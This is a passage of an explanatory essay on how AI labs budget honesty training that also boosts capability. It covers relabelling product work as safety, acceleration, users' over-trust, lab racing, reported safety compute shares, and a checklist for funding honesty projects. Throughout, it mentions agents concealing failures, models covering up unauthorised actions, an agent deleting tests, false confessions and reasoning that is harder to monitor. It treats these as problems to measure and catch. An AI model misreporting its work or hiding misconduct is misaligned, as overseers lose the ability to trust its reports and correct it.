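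Candour can also cost more than the training itself if the training makes the product worse. Self-report fine-tuning, for example, reduced GPT-4.1's factual accuracy. If each unit of candour training did 1 unit of damage to the product, the candour would cost 10 instead of 8. A laboratory could avoid this damage by training a separate copy for auditing, but it would then have to pay to run that copy.

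A release standard like the one GPT-6.1 Astra failed can shift the cost of candour from the safety budget to the product team. If the standard made a unit of candour worth 5 to the product team, the team would buy it for 4. The safety budget would still have to pay for the tests, which would need to catch misconduct that the model tries to hide.

### Relabelling product work as safety

A laboratory that wants to look responsible could count the first three units as safety spending, which would double its reported safety budget from 12 to 24 without any change to its models.

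Honesty training is easy to relabel because it often serves both safety and capability. Safety benchmarks can make relabeling easier, since scores on some of them rise with general capability. Executives' descriptions of safety work can also be loose enough to cover a lot of product work. Tech Brew, summarizing an April 2026 article in The New Yorker, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

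One reply is that outsiders can audit computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic described it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals. They argue that a company could cheat the basic version of this scheme, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

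An audit like this would catch a company that logs an ordinary training run as safety research. It is less helpful for deciding how to count a run that really makes a model both more honest and better at programming. It would help to know how much the laboratory spent beyond what its product team would have spent, but a log of computing jobs doesn't show that.

### Paying for what would happen anyway

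Safety money can also be wasted without anyone mislabeling anything. Suppose the safety team pays for the first three units because it sincerely cares about honesty. The product team would have bought them anyway, so it now has 12 left over, which it may spend on capability. The models are no more honest than they would have been, and the safety team has in effect funded capability research.

The best defense of spending safety money on honesty training that also raises capability is that somebody has to fund the first test. A product team has little reason to pay for a method that nobody has shown to work. If it would have found the method by itself in a year, and the safety team's experiment convinces it in three months, the safety money has made models more honest nine months sooner. That may be well worth it, but the safety team should stop paying once the product team is convinced.

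### Speeding up AI

The objection that alignment work can make AI arrive sooner came up in the debate over RLHF. One commenter on AE Studio's post argued that RLHF has made the alignment problem worse because it makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to build more of it. The commenter also argued that RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, so the models look safe whether or not they are. As an example, the commenter said that a company could use RLHF to train a model that removes spambots or to train spambots that people find more convincing, and that the spambots are easier to make.

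One reply is that the world is moving toward more powerful AI anyway, and that without techniques like RLHF, leading models would explain how to make anthrax or bombs to anyone who asked. On this view, capability gains that come with some safety are better than gains that come with none.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. If companies would have built useful chatbots another way at about the same time, RLHF did little harm and brought some protection. If chatbots needed RLHF to become good enough to attract enormous investment, the harm could be large. Neither side of the exchange quantified this.

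Most of the honesty training described earlier probably accelerates AI development only slightly. An extra point of accuracy matters little when Anthropic was already developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The objection is stronger against methods with large capability gains, which are also the most likely to pay for themselves.

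*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge longer to build up, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. In one version of the model, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces the chance to 14%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

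Gan also tests rules that give safety a constant share. A laboratory loses little by committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. Honesty training falls under this exception when its capability gain makes up for the resources it uses. A laboratory that promises a fixed share of its computing power to safety might therefore do better to use that share for other safety work and separately fund honesty training that raises capability.

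If honesty training brings a model to its target two weeks early, the laboratory could also spend those weeks testing it. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes a broader version of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that capabilities must advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up.

### Trusting models more

People may take more risks with a model that seems reliable. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of every 100 jobs and reports none of the failures. The customer checks every job and catches 90% of the failures, so 2 get through. After training, the agent fails on 10 jobs and reports 8 of the failures. The customer fixes those 8 and stops checking the rest, so the other 2 still get through.

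The customer is much better off, with more finished work and far less checking. But if the customer now gives the agent 1,000 jobs instead of 100, 20 failures get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures do, since broken web pages are a nuisance but corrupted medical databases could be a disaster.

The customer could still check half of the jobs that the agent reports as successful, which would catch about 0.9 of the 2 hidden failures per 100 jobs and leave 1.1. The customer would then do half as much checking as before and have fewer accidents.

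A more serious risk is that users who trust one kind of report from an agent will come to trust another. If an agent reliably admits failed tests, its users may also believe it when it says it stayed within its instructions. None of the calibration or abstention experiments measured whether agents are honest about following instructions, so the results don't justify relaxing checks on it.

### Racing between laboratories

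Competition could help honesty training spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top," in which good practices at one company push others to adopt them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Companies would need even less encouragement to adopt honesty training that also raises capability.

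Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

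Safety budgets still face a problem after every laboratory has adopted the profitable honesty training, which then gives none of them a lead. A laboratory that spends more on honesty beyond that point does so alone, and its rivals can put the same money into capability.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

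A capability gain from honesty training can't remove this pressure, though it may make a delay easier to bear. A law requiring every laboratory to train for honesty could do more, because each would still pay for the training but none would fall behind the others by doing it. Amodei's proposals for legislation include testing, auditing and limits on speed.

### What laboratories have spent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work on the dangers of highly advanced AI and said it would devote 20% of its computing power to this work over four years. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got the promised resources. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders reportedly repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company disbanded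 the team in May 2024 after its heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

By then, OpenAI had already profited from RLHF, an alignment technique that improved its products, but that success didn't protect the team whose work had no obvious customer. We would expect this from the budget model, though one case can't show that it always happens, and the accounts come largely from unnamed people.

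Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development led by AI systems used about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures, which it expects to change if laboratories agree to slow down.

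The three percentages measure different things:

| Figure | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Computing power over four years |
| What OpenAI's team reportedly received | 1–2% | One team's computing power |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | 6% | All safety work, as a share of research and development computing power in one week |

We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic spends three times as much on safety as OpenAI did. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers more than research and development, so we can't take 6% of it to get a dollar figure for safety spending.

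None of these figures separates honesty training from other safety work, or shows how much honesty training the product teams paid for. We would need both numbers to test the funding argument directly. If a laboratory published even one week's split between its safety and product budgets, that would be informative.

A safety budget includes staff and time as well as computing power. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research, although Amodei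 recommends that the law require more than 60.

These measures set Anthropic back, but less than they may seem to. Anthropic has continued smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei expects these to make up for some of the lost time. We also can't say how large a shift 100 people is without knowing the total number of technical staff.

Anthropic moved people into safety work as its models improved quickly. If capability gains were making safety cheaper, it might have moved people out of that work instead. Some of the work is on security, though, which better self-reports wouldn't replace.

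### Anthropic's shift in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year from trying to understand models completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

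Lindsey's reasons suggest that checking honesty can cost more when models are more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, developers have to examine its internal workings to find out what it was doing, which takes specialized tools and people.

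AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team now spends considerable effort investigating these incidents. A model that reliably confessed would make this work easier, but investigators would still need a way to detect false confessions.

The shift is a choice within safety research, so we can't infer from it whether Anthropic's safety spending has gone up or down. It does put the safety budget at risk of paying for work that a product team would have funded, and that risk grows as the research gets closer to present-day products. Finding the cause of an agent's bad behavior, for example, helps sell agents. Product teams have no similar reason to fund work toward a complete understanding of a model, so if the safety team stops funding it, probably nobody else will.

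### What to ask of a proposed honesty project

Suppose a research team asks for 8 units from the safety budget to train a coding agent to report honestly on its work. It promises that the training will also make the agent better at programming. Before agreeing, the person in charge of the budget could ask:

1. Which self-report will improve? If the agent will only get better at predicting whether its code works, the project may do nothing for admissions of misconduct.
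2. What would the product team do without this money? If it already plans to do the same training, the safety budget should pay only for what it adds, such as harder tests or an earlier start.
3. What is the capability gain compared with? The team should have trained a correctness-only version with equal computing power, several times over.
4. Does the agent stay honest when it has a reason to lie? Tests should give it something to hide and some advantage in hiding it. They should also include simple questions, since the damage from self-report fine-tuning didn't show up on hard exams.
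5. Who gets the gain? If the project would return 4 to the product team, that team can contribute 4.
6. How much sooner will more capable models arrive, and will the laboratory spend any of that time on testing?
7. Which checks will people drop once the agent's reports improve? Someone should have the authority to keep them, and money to pay for them.
8. When does the safety team stop paying? If the project works and makes money, the product team should take it over by an agreed date.

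Good answers to the capability questions don't make up for bad answers to the honesty questions. If the project will make the agent a better programmer but no more likely to admit that it deleted the tests, the product team should pay for it. The 8 units would be better spent on the 2 units of candour that nobody else will fund.
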